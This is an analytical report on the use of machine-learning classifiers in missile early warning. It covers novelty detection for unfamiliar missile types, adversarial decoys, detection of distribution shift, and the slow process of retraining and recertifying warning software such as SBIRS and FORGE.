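A useful test of a warning model would have two teams try to fool it, one with only what a foreign state could plausibly know and the other with full access. The difference between their results would show how much the defence depends on secrecy. The first team would also have to work within the limits of real missiles, or its success rate would mean little.

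### Whether a state wants its missiles recognised

Dalvi and Hardt model an opponent who wants to avoid an unfavourable label. A nuclear-armed state often wants its missiles to be recognised, because deterrence depends on what its opponents believe about them. A secret ability to fool a detector adds nothing to deterrence. In these models, a state that gains more from being recognised than from being missed does best by changing nothing.

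An adversary's incentive to exploit the training data depends on what its missile is for. A state planning a surprise attack on command centres would gain from a late or mistaken warning, as the Soviet Union might have gained with its orbital missile. A state firing back after a nuclear attack has less to hide, because its opponent already knows that a nuclear war has begun. It might still want to confuse missile defences, but decoys can do that without affecting launch detection.

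A state that launches conventional missiles usually has a strong interest in having them recognized accurately. Russia's notice to the United States before its first Oreshnik strike is consistent with this. If a state became known for disguising its missiles, other governments would have less reason to trust a harmless label on any of its launches, and its conventional strikes would put it at greater risk.

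Governments do not publish their reasons for shaping a missile's signature, so these incentives are inferred from what states stand to gain and lose. They suggest that a state is most likely to exploit a warning model deliberately in a small surprise attack, where even a short delay could matter. For most other purposes, a state can expect to gain more from changes that are useful regardless of its opponent's software, such as a heavier payload or a flight path that is harder to intercept. Those changes would still shift the data, even though they were not designed to fool the model.

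## Recognising missile types absent from the training data

An ordinary model has no correct label for a new missile type, so defenders would like the model to flag the missile as unfamiliar. Several methods make this possible, but each also flags some known missiles as unfamiliar, and none can detect a new type that looks exactly like an old one.

### Why a classifier gives a new missile an old name

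A neural network usually calculates a score z for each class it knows, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A conventional classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 and cover only the known classes, so one of those classes has to get the highest probability. In *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues describe this as a built-in constraint.

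Softmax also discards useful information about how high the scores are overall, because only the differences between them affect the result. Suppose a model knows three missile types and gives a familiar missile scores of 12, 7 and 7, which softmax converts to a probability of 98.7 per cent for the first type. A new missile that fits all three types poorly might score 2, −3 and −3, and the first type would get the same probability.

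Rejecting low-probability answers will catch a missile that falls between two known types, but it can miss one that resembles none of them. *Learning and the Unknown* also distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones.

Gaps in a reference library can also lead to misidentification. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to recognise 40 civilian vehicles in radar images. The training set showed 30 of the vehicles from two viewing angles and the other ten from only one. Shaya then tested the network on those ten at the angle missing from their training images, rotating the groups so that every vehicle was tested this way once. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified these vehicles correctly 9 per cent of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 in 89.5 per cent of images.

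Accuracy was higher, at 22.4 per cent, when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. When 30 vehicles did, the network had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of them. A missile model could similarly misidentify an ordinary flight of a type that analysts had recorded only on lofted flights, if the library held ordinary flights of most other types.

### Open-set recognition and openness

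*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the standard definition of open-set recognition. The training data are incomplete and unknown classes can appear in use, so the model has to classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject the rest.

An ordinary classifier assigns a known class to every possible measurement, however far it is from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues call the resulting danger open-space risk. It is the share of the region labelled "known" that lies far from the training data. They look for the classifier that minimises

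open-space risk + c × error on the training data

where c sets the balance between the two. Drawing a tight boundary around each known missile type lowers the open-space risk, but the model will then reject more ordinary flights of those types.

They also define openness, which measures how incomplete the training data are:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

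Target classes are those the model is supposed to recognise. If a model trains on 20 missile types, must recognise all 20, and two new ones appear in use, the openness is 1 − √(40/42), or 2.4 per cent. With 20 new types, it is 18.4 per cent. A new type raises openness by the same amount whether it closely resembles an old one or is completely different, though a close resemblance makes it much harder to flag. Defenders cannot calculate openness for a future war because they do not know how many new types they will meet.

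### Ways to score unfamiliarity

OpenMax, one of the earliest methods for neural networks, adds an "unknown" class to the output. Developers first average the network's scores over the correctly classified training examples of each class. They measure how far each example lies from its class average and fit a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying extremes, to the largest distances. In simplified form, the chance that a distance d is abnormally large for class k is

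F_k(d) = 1 − exp[−(d / λ_k)^κ_k]

where λ_k and κ_k come from the fit. For a new event, OpenMax multiplies the score of each leading class by 1 − F_k and moves the remainder to "unknown". Suppose the scores are 8, 2 and 1, and F is 0.9 for the top class and 0 for the others. The top score falls to 0.8, "unknown" gets 7.2, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 99 per cent. The method fails when the network gives a new missile much the same scores as an old type. It also needs enough examples to show what an extreme one looks like, and ten test flights provide only a few.

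Other methods measure distance in feature space, meaning the set of numbers the network extracts from an event before choosing a class. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) does this for drone radio signals with the Mahalanobis distance:

d_k(z) = √[(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)]

In this formula, z is the list of features, μ_k is the average for class k, and Σ_k describes how the features vary together within the class. If burn time is the only feature and a class has an average of 170 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, a missile that burns for 185 seconds is at a distance of 5 from that class. The model rejects an event if its distance from the nearest class is more than three standard deviations above that class's average distance.

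If the distances follow a bell curve, that rule wrongly rejects about four of 3,000 known events. If they don't, the only general guarantee is that it rejects no more than 300. A Σ_k estimated from ten recorded flights has no inverse if there are ten or more features, so developers have to simplify it or use data from other missile types. The distance is also useless if the network has learned to ignore the feature in which the new missile differs.

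An energy score restores the information that softmax discards. It is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_j)

and a high value means that the event matches no class well. In the earlier example, the familiar missile has an energy of about −12 and the new one about −2, although softmax gave them the same probability. But a network's scores often grow with the strength of the signal, so an unfamiliar missile with a very bright plume could still get a low energy.

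A reconstruction method trains a network to compress known signals and rebuild them. The error is

e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the original signal and x̂ is the rebuilt one. A large error suggests an unfamiliar signal. However, a network that has learned to stretch and shrink ordinary brightness curves may also rebuild the curve of a fast-burn missile quite well. A more flexible network can rebuild almost anything.

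All these scores need a threshold, and conformal p-values provide one with a guarantee. Developers set aside n known events for calibration and calculate

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration events at least as odd as x) / (n + 1)

If a new event comes from the same distribution as the calibration events, the chance that p is 1 per cent or less is at most 1 per cent. This limits how often familiar events are flagged as new, but it does not guarantee that the model will catch new missiles. With ten calibration flights of one type, the smallest possible p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a 1 per cent threshold would never flag anything. That threshold requires at least 99 flights.

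### Tests with aircraft, vehicles and stars

In *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested open-set methods on radar range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an object reflects along the radar's line of sight. They simulated the echoes of 15 airborne objects and used eight of the objects for preliminary training. For five of the other seven, the model received five or ten examples each. It had to recognise these five known types and reject the remaining two.

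The method draws a sphere around each known class in feature space and rejects anything outside the spheres. The table gives each method's AUROC with ten examples per type. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random unknown object as less familiar than a random known one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Unknowns: two of the seven types | Unknowns: a cruise missile and a towed decoy |
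|---|---|---|
| PN-SVDD | 59% | 56% |
| PEELER | 70% | 26% |
| SnaTCHer | 80% | 76% |
| GEL | 63% | 92% |
| Xu and colleagues' spheres | 93% | 96% |

The cruise missile and the decoy were the harder case because at some angles their echoes resembled those of an F-16 fighter, one of the known types. PEELER scored far below chance, meaning it usually rated the unknown objects as more familiar than the known ones. It still named 90 per cent of the known objects correctly. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites evidence that models with better accuracy on known classes tend to reject unknown ones better, but PEELER's results show that developers cannot rely on this. GEL went from one of the worst methods to nearly the best when the unknown objects changed, so a method's performance on one set of held-out objects is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

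Even the best-performing method here would wrongly flag many known objects as unknown if used for missile warning. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of known objects, the spheres still accepted 6.8 per cent of the cruise missile and decoy echoes as known. The same simulation software produced all the training and test echoes. A new ballistic missile may be a modified version of an old one, and so harder to tell from its predecessor than a cruise missile is from a bomber.

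Radar images can also be a misleading test because the background can reveal the vehicle type. With the vehicle blacked out, Shaya's network still identified 73 per cent of the images in MSTAR, a standard radar dataset of ten military vehicles, from the surrounding ground. An open-set method could therefore seem to recognise a held-out vehicle as new when it has only detected unfamiliar ground. In missile data, the launch site could mislead developers in the same way.

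Astronomy offers a closer comparison with a plume's brightness curve, and its data include real examples of unfamiliar types. In *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE*, Sasli, Fontinele Nunes and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,497 objects from six classes that brighten and fade, such as supernovae. They tested it on 53 objects of other kinds, combining 14 measures of unfamiliarity and aiming for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

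| Objects outside the six classes | Number | AUROC | Flagged at about 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical novae | 37 | 92% | 7 |
| Other kinds | 16 | 73% | 1 |

The model had an AUROC of 92 per cent but flagged only 19 per cent of the novae. When Sasli and colleagues loosened the threshold until the model flagged 13 per cent of ordinary objects, it caught 81 per cent of the novae but only five of the 16 others. AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, but a warning crew could use only the strictest ones.

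Sasli and colleagues also checked whether holding out a known class is a fair substitute for a real novelty. They chose the best measure of unfamiliarity on five held-out classes and applied it to a sixth, which raised the average AUROC from 75 to 81 per cent. Choosing the measure the same way lowered the average AUROC on the real novelties from 62 to 55 per cent. The novelties were few and varied, unlike the large, consistent held-out classes. A developer who holds out the SS-18 or another well-recorded missile may therefore overestimate how well a model will flag a type that nobody has observed.

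New sensors can also raise the false-alarm rate. When Sasli and colleagues gave their model another service's denser measurements of known objects, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent. At 3,000 events a year, that would mean 72 false flags instead of 18. Recalibrating the threshold on the new measurements, without retraining the classifier, brought the rate back to 0.6 per cent. Missile warning crews could face a similar problem when Next-Gen OPIR satellites start sending data.

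### Limits on learning to detect unseen data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang and colleagues (2022) asked when a method trained only on known classes can learn to detect unknown ones. They call the task learnable if, with enough training data, a method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result, whatever the unknown data are. They proved that the task is not learnable in general when known and unknown data overlap, because the best label in the overlap depends on what the unknown data look like, and the training data contain no information about this.

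They found that the task can be impossible even without overlap if there are infinitely many possible measurements and the classifiers have a finite VC dimension (the measure of complexity in the earlier error bound). It becomes learnable under certain restrictions, for example when there are finitely many possible measurements and the set of available classifiers is rich enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) obtains more positive results by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the unknown distribution. That helps less in missile warning, where the defender can't know beforehand how much data will be enough.

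A simple bound shows what overlap costs. Let D be the total variation distance between a known and a new missile type, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two types assign to any one set of measurements. For any method,

share of new missiles flagged ≤ share of known missiles flagged + D

If D is 0.3 and the method flags 1 per cent of the known missiles, it can flag at most 31 per cent of the new ones. A better algorithm cannot exceed this limit, but a better sensor can raise it by increasing D.

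### One odd event or a changed stream

Establishing that the whole stream of launches has changed takes several samples and is a different task from flagging one unusual launch. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for this kind of change.

The test gives a network one old example and one new one and asks which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess and will be right half the time. After n pairs with S correct answers, the test calculates

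M = exp(S) / (½ + ½e)ⁿ

and raises an alert when M reaches 100. Each correct answer multiplies M by about 1.46, and each wrong one by about 0.54. If there has been no shift, the chance that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. Even a network that is always right needs 13 events to raise the alert. In the simulated aircraft experiments of Hindy and colleagues, a version of this test took an average of about 15 runs to detect a failing camera and 22 to detect a new airport. An older method took 38 and 63.

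The test would miss a few new missiles among many ordinary launches. M tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of launches are of a new type, even a network that recognises all of them can be right only 50.5 per cent of the time, because it has to guess on the rest. The new type would have to make up about a quarter of all launches before M tended to grow. Developers could tune the formula for a 1 per cent change, but the test would then need about 92,000 events, or about 30 years of data at 3,000 events a year.

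*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, published in November 2026, compares three open-source monitoring tools and reports a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. Networks were trained on one collection of aerial photographs and tested on others, and on one of these a network's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent. Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 photographs with those from the original collection, and generally detected the change more often with larger groups. One statistical test detected it consistently even with 16.

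The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, processed each photograph separately in about 0.1 to 4 milliseconds. Its AUROC was only 71 to 77 per cent, and its false-positive rate was 83 to 88 per cent when the true-positive rate was set at 95 per cent.

The reported delays exclude the time needed to collect a group of events, which would be by far the longest delay in missile warning. At 3,000 events a year, a group of 16 takes about two days to collect and a group of 64 about eight. Monitoring events in groups could reveal that a new satellite or a busy launch year had made a model unreliable, but in peacetime it would be too slow to help with an unfamiliar missile already in flight.

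Several flags close together are much stronger evidence of a new missile type than one. If a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of launches of known types and its errors are independent, the chance of five or more false flags in 20 such launches is about one in 730,000. But one cause can produce many errors at once, as unusual sunlight did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A crew would need to rule out a sensor fault before treating a cluster of flags as a raid by new missiles.

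### Thirty false flags for one new missile

If a warning system sees 3,000 events a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them as unknown, it raises 30 false flags, or about one every 12 days. A new foreign missile type might fly once that year. The table shows what share of flags would be correct if the model had an 80 per cent chance of flagging that missile, and if it had a 19 per cent chance, the rate Sasli and colleagues found for novae.

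| Known events wrongly flagged | False flags a year | Share correct, 80% chance | Share correct, 19% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 21% | 6% |

The stricter threshold in the bottom row produces fewer false flags, but it also makes the model less likely to flag the new missile. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-flag rate is this low would take about a year without a single false flag.

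Even a correct flag will often have a harmless cause, because a good novelty detector should flag many new or modified space rockets on their first flights. Software could check each flag against public launch schedules before passing it to a person.

### What an "unknown" report should trigger

Missile-warning software that discards objects it cannot identify would be dangerous. If the software labels a missile's type "unknown", the launch alert should stay in place, especially if a physical threshold on brightness and speed triggered it. The system can keep tracking the missile, estimate its path from physics, and direct other sensors towards it. It should also widen its estimates of range and payload, because the figures for a known type no longer apply.

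An "unknown" label does little by itself to establish that an attack is under way. Suppose that a fifth of the missiles in an attack would be new types, that 0.5 per cent of benign launches involve new types, and that the model flags as unknown 80 per cent of new objects and 1 per cent of known ones. It would then flag 16.8 per cent of attacking missiles and 1.4 per cent of benign launches, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 12. If the odds were 1 to 100,000 before the flag, they rise only to about 1 to 8,300.

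A broad label would often help crews more than "unknown", and it is safer than a guess at the exact type. Sasli and colleagues' system calculates a set of classes meant to include the right one 90 per cent of the time, and publishes a specific classification only if the set contains a single class. If the set contains several classes that are all supernovae, the system reports "supernova". A missile model could likewise report "long-range, solid fuel, type uncertain".

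The threshold for labelling a missile "unknown" should also depend on how much data has arrived. When Sasli and colleagues used a single threshold for all objects, their alarm wrongly flagged 10 per cent of known objects with nine or more measurements and none of those with three or fewer, five days after first detection. They fixed this by grouping objects with similar numbers of measurements and calibrating each group separately. A missile model would need the same correction, because a satellite may have observed the missile only three times when the crew wants a first answer. The model can then replace an early "unknown" as more of the burn becomes visible.

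Software can detect some gaps in its library before analysing the signal. Shaya suggests comparing each image's viewing angle with the angles in the library for every candidate class, and sending the image to an analyst if the difference is large. Missile software could do the same with viewing angle, flight path and sensor type. An analyst may not have time to identify the missile during a half-hour flight, but the crew would know that the library had no comparable recording.

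Human review is more useful after the event. In a simulation by Sasli and colleagues, a reviewer inspected the most suspicious objects in batches of 20, and the software re-ranked the rest after each batch. The reviewer found 60 per cent of the unfamiliar objects after inspecting 100 of the 1,628 objects, and 83 per cent after inspecting 250. Without re-ranking, the reviewer found 34 per cent after 100 inspections. The simulated reviewer always gave the right answer, which a missile analyst with a few seconds of infrared data could not do.

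### Objects built to look familiar

Novelty detection works only if a new object's measurements differ from those in the training data. If a decoy exactly reproduces the measurements of a known warhead, D in the earlier bound is zero, and the model flags the decoy no more often than the real warhead. With a 1 per cent false-flag rate, it would flag about one in 100 perfect decoys. The same limit applies to a warhead disguised by anti-simulation.

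A missile can also be new in a way that the sensor cannot detect. Russia's Avangard glider, for example, should raise no flag during the boost phase because its SS-19 booster is familiar. The crew would need measurements from after the glider separates to discover what is new about it.

An attacker could instead make every object in a cluster look different and unfamiliar. A model that flagged them all as unknown would be correct, but the flags would not help find the warhead.

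## Retraining and recertifying warning software

An "unknown" label helps a crew with one launch, but the software will keep giving missiles of that type the same label until engineers add the type. Retraining a classifier can be quick, but deploying the new version takes longer because changed warning software must be recertified, which means testing and formally approving it before operational use.

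### The update cycle

No government has published a procedure for retraining a missile warning model, but the likely steps follow from how the United States updates its ordinary warning software. When new intelligence arrives, usually from a foreign test flight, analysts revise the threat model. Developers use it to simulate launches and retrain the classifier on both old and new examples. They run regression tests to check that the new version still handles everything the old one did. The new version then runs in parallel with the old one on live data, while crews act only on the old version's reports. Finally, a board or commander approves the change.

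Each step can begin only when the one before it is finished. If analysts need four months to revise the threat model, and developers and testers need one month for retraining, two for regression tests, three for parallel running and one for approval, the software will lag behind the missile by 11 months. If the adversary changes the missile every three years, the software will be out of date about 31 per cent of the time. Cutting the retraining from a month to a day would still leave a lag of about 10 months, because most of the delay comes before and after it. The Pentagon's 2026 request for software that keeps threat models current suggests that it sees a delay in the early steps.

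### Who may change the software

Configuration control means nobody may change a system's hardware, software or settings without a recorded request, a review and formal approval. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction assigns this job to the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office. Hayes describes the office as relying on "strict control of the architectures and operational procedures", and separate instructions cover its Operations Review Boards and Configuration Control Boards. Another STRATCOM office certifies the satellites' data for theatre and strategic warning. It is not publicly known how long the boards take, or whether they would treat a retrained model as new software or as new data.

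The boards have good reason to be strict. Hayes warns that a wrong setting in the theatre warning system could affect the strategic one, which shares its satellites and control station. A retrained model might also work well for theatre warning but produce too many false reports for strategic warning.

The instruction also describes arrangements that would help engineers introduce a new version safely. Two fixed control sites can run at the same time, one as prime and the other as backup. If a system fault keeps producing false reports, a theatre warning crew may shut off its outgoing messages until the fault is fixed. With a trained model, the crew would also need the previous version ready to load.

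### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. The Air Force then built a separate centre in Colorado Springs where engineers could test software away from the live system.

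Retraining would make this kind of accident more likely. Developers need thousands of realistic simulated attacks to train and test a model, and any of them could cause a false alarm if it reached the live system without being marked as simulated. Spoken reports already have a safeguard against this, because during an exercise the theatre warning crew must say "exercise" three times at the start of its report.

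The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty computer chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages laid out like real attack reports, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros, and screens at command posts showed changing numbers of nonexistent missiles. A test on separate equipment would not have found the faulty chip, so engineers also need to run new software on the operational equipment, with live data but no route for its reports to reach commanders.

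### Two upgrades to the SBIRS ground software

Two upgrades to the ground software for the SBIRS satellites provide the best public evidence of how long approval takes. The dates come from DOT&E, including its later report, *SBIRS*.

| Stage | Block 10 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated testing by the contractor and programme office | 30 January to 17 May 2016 | 5 December 2018 to 28 February 2019 |
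| Operational testing | 12 June to 30 August 2016 | 8 April to 12 July 2019 |
| Acceptance for operations | December 2016 | 29 August 2019 |
| Start of integrated testing to acceptance | 10 to 11 months | Nearly 9 months |

These periods exclude the time developers spent writing the software. The two acceptances were about 32 months apart. Neither upgrade was a retrained model, and the Air Force might accept a smaller change sooner, but both show how much checking it expects before it relies on new warning software.

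A change like Block 20's improved filtering of background clutter would affect a trained classifier even if nobody retrained it, because the classifier would receive different data about the same missile. Testers would have to recheck the classifier whenever engineers changed the software that prepares its input.

By planning early, testers got data for 74 per cent of the measures in Block 20's operational test from the integrated tests, which DOT&E estimates saved 37 days. The Air Force's test centre issued its classified report on 28 August 2019, and the Air Force accepted the software the next day, before DOT&E had published its own full evaluation. According to DOT&E's initial review, Block 20 performed well but missed the required level on some measures. The Air Force can therefore accept a new version as good enough to use even if it has not passed every test.

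Block 10 ran in parallel with the old ground system during its operational test of about 80 days. At 3,000 events a year, an 80-day run would cover about 650 events. If the outputs of the old and new versions matched on all of them, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the two differ on fewer than about 0.5 per cent of such events. A parallel run would catch a badly broken update, but nearly all the events would be benign, and both versions could make the same error on a new missile.

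### Threats that testers could not emulate

In 2016 DOT&E advised the Air Force to include "comprehensive threat representation" when it tested Block 20. Three years later, DOT&E found that the Air Force "lacked the capability to emulate some current emerging threats to SBIRS", which would make it harder to judge how the system performed against some realistic threats. DOT&E repeated its advice for the next round of tests.

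In this finding, "threats to SBIRS" seems more likely to mean attacks on the warning system itself, such as hacking or jamming, than new missiles. The 2016 report linked threat representation with cybersecurity and with the system's ability to survive an attack. Testers of a retrained missile classifier would still face a similar difficulty with new missiles.

### FORGE and smaller deliveries

The Space Force is replacing the SBIRS ground software with Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which will also handle data from Next-Gen OPIR. After early trouble, the Space Force split the programme into four parts: a framework for running applications, the software that processes sensor data, satellite command and control, and relay stations. In March 2025 Colonel Rob Davis, who oversaw the programme, promised deliveries once or "a couple times a year" instead of one big release,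 according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment*.

| Date | Delivery | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Framework, with new computers and an operating system | Accepted for operations |
| 23 September 2025 | Software that processes sensor data | Accepted for operations |
| October 2026 | Infrared data from geosynchronous satellites | Reported as added, formal acceptance unclear |

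The first delivery was partly a demonstration that the framework could run vital data processing applications in an operational setting, according to SatNews' *SSC achieves operational acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center OBAC on FORGE* (2024). The date of the second delivery comes from Space Operations Command, whose 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted it. In April 2025 that delivery was still due in the summer, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. The source for the October 2026 addition is Griffith (2026), *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*, an article about the company that wrote the software, published on an investors' website.

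These steps came about 17 and 13 months apart, which is slower than Davis's target but roughly twice as fast as the two SBIRS upgrades. In October 2025 SciTec expected four more operational milestones, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials expected the command and control part to be fully working in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025).

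Splitting the software into parts should make it easier to replace a classifier without rebuilding everything around it. An officer in the 11th Squadron told Space Systems Command that the new applications allow more accurate messages and faster development. Neither command gave figures, and neither said that FORGE uses a trained model to identify missile types. The parts also still depend on each other, since a better tracking program would change the data a classifier receives.

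### What retraining can break

A neural network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every missile type. If developers train it only on a new type, the weights change to fit the new examples, and the network may no longer tell the old ones apart. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually prevent it by mixing old recordings into each round of training.

A single accuracy figure can hide errors that retraining introduces. For example, a test set of 2,000 recordings might include 20 of a rare older missile, all of which the network identifies correctly. If retraining corrects 40 errors on other types but makes the network misidentify all 20 of these, overall accuracy still rises by one percentage point.

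Testing each type separately would reveal this, but it can easily miss small declines. If the network's accuracy on a type has dropped to 90 per cent, it still has a 35 per cent chance of identifying ten out of ten recordings correctly. Separate tests can also indicate a decline where there is none. With 40 independent tests, one for each type, and a 5 per cent chance of this error in each, the chance of at least one error is 87 per cent. Testers then have to decide whether to delay a useful update over a result that may be due to chance.

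Retraining can also change how often a fixed alarm threshold produces false alarms. Suppose a model's scores for benign events follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and engineers set the threshold 3.09 above the average, so that one event in 1,000 exceeds it. If retraining widens the standard deviation to 1.2 and nobody moves the threshold, one event in 200 will exceed it. At 3,000 events a year, false alarms would rise from three to 15. Engineers can reset the threshold with conformal p-values, but they need at least 999 calibration events to achieve a rate of one in 1,000.

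Test recordings become less reliable as a test the more developers reuse them. If developers try 20 versions on the same 400 recordings and keep the best, they are partly selecting for luck. Even if every version were 95 per cent accurate, the best would score nearly 97 per cent, assuming independent errors. The versions would probably share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but it builds up as developers reuse the recordings for each release. TRW's engineers had a related problem when they adjusted their decoy software to fit the flight they were using to judge it.

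The usual remedy is to give a separate team a sealed set of recordings, which it uses to test only the final version. Missile warning has few recordings to spare for this. Block 10's testers played back recordings of old events, and the same recordings would be an obvious choice for testing every later version.

Two versions of the software can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If both are right 99 per cent of the time, they could disagree on up to 2 per cent of events, or 60 a year at the same event rate. A crew that had learned where the old version went wrong would have to learn the new version's mistakes.

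### How often to update

A simple model shows how staleness and the cost of updating together determine the best interval. Let the monthly loss from an outdated model grow at rate a, so that t months after an update it is a × t. Let each update cost C. If updates come every T months, the average monthly cost is

aT/2 + C/T

The first term grows as updates become rarer, and the second grows as they become more frequent. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

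T = √(2C/a)

If a is 1 and C is 18, the best interval is 6 months.

| Months between updates | Loss from staleness | Cost of updates | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.6 | 16.6 |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds only 25 per cent to the cost. But if an engineer's estimate of C/a is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval will be wrong by a factor of ten and the cost will be about five times the minimum.

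The table assumes that each update is current on the day it enters service. If analysis, testing and approval take d months, every version is d months old when crews start using it, which adds a × d to the monthly cost. A nine-month delay, about as long as Block 20's testing and approval took, raises the lowest total from 6 to 15. Cutting the delay to three months would lower it to 9, which saves more than any change in the interval could in this example.

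Neither a nor C is known for missile warning. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem for RAND, a research organisation, using data on network intrusions and malware. Their report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, recommends splitting a dataset into segments to estimate how fast the data decay, and from that a model's "shelf life" before it needs complete retraining. Developers of missile-warning software could train a model on flights up to a certain year and test it on later ones. This would measure how much accuracy the model loses to changes that adversaries have revealed, but not to missiles or flight paths that they are saving for a war.

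Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of values below each point in two samples and takes the largest difference. It needs plenty of data. With burn times from 100 older flights and ten recent ones, the test would detect a change at the usual 5 per cent significance level only if that difference reached about 45 percentage points.

C is even harder to estimate, because it includes the risk that an update will cause a disaster. In the example, C might consist of 8 units for the work and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 units to a fault. If the chance were one in 100, C would be 108 and the best interval almost 15 months. If it were one in 10,000, C would be 9 and the best interval about four months. Engineers would need about 3,000 updates without a serious fault, or 1,500 years at two updates a year, to show with 95 per cent confidence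 that the chance is below one in 1,000.

A crisis could raise both a and C. An adversary might reveal new behaviour, which would make an old model more dangerous, and a fault in a new model could do more harm than in peacetime. If both rose tenfold, the best interval would stay the same. The calculation therefore gives no reason to rush or freeze updates in a crisis without an estimate of which risk has grown more.

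### Lessons from electronic warfare

The US Air Force has decades of experience updating threat data for electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals. Its aircraft carry files that identify known enemy signals and guide the response, much as a signature library identifies known missiles. Under the Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), engineers worked around the clock on emergency changes until they finished. They aimed to complete urgent changes in ten days and saved routine ones for scheduled updates.

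Under the same instruction, engineers sent units a message before a fix was ready, describing how a changed threat would affect their equipment and recommending tactics to use in the meantime. Missile warning crews could use similar advice before new code is approved, such as a notice that their software will probably mislabel a certain new missile.

The service later decided that its updates were too slow. Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded the wing responsible for them, said in 2023 that F-15s and B-52s had received updates every quarter. He wanted to send out a fix within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat, a goal he called a "moonshot" in Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the time between updates and the second is the time taken to respond to a threat. In the RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries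 in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2023), Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues called for even faster reprogramming, in seconds to minutes, against the most advanced threats.

A quick update helps only if units load it. In an exercise that Koslov described to Breaking Defense, a fighter unit "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat missing from its files. Engineers sent an update in time for the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had arrived, flew without it and lost again. The unit loaded the update the following day and did much better. The U.S. Air Force had required units to confirm that they had loaded each change since at least 1994.

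By late 2024 a squadron in the wing had halved the time it took to produce files for the Marine Corps' F-35s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. The Navy said this had cut "days" from the schedule. If that halved the time, the work still took days, far longer than three hours. Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, would not give the current figure. One of the tools he most wanted was software to pick out new or unusual signals from the recordings that aircraft bring back, but he had not yet found any that convinced him. The difficulty of recognising new signals thus held up updates in electronic warfare too.

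Engineers cannot simply copy this approach for missile warning. The fighter unit learned within a day whether its update worked, while the crews of a strategic warning system may never see the kind of attack their update was meant to detect. A bad file in one type of aircraft also puts fewer people at risk than a false report of nuclear attack.

### Approving data and code separately

Electronic warfare offers one useful precedent. The 1994 instruction let the operating command authorise changes to threat data, tactics and equipment settings, while a different command handled improvements to hardware and other software. The people who best understood a new threat could therefore change the data without having the whole program approved again.

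This division suits a missile library that compares each plume with stored signatures and picks the closest. Adding a signature can change an event's label only to the new type. Engineers can run every archived recording through the new library, list the labels that change and have an analyst check them, perhaps in a day.

Retraining a neural network is riskier because it can change the label of any event. It can even make the network confuse two old missile types that have nothing to do with the new one. The network's weights are stored as data, but they determine how the program behaves, so they should go through the same tests as code. If the network classifies missiles by their distance from each type's average features, and those features capture what is new about the missile, developers could avoid some of this testing by adding only the new type's average and leaving the network unchanged.

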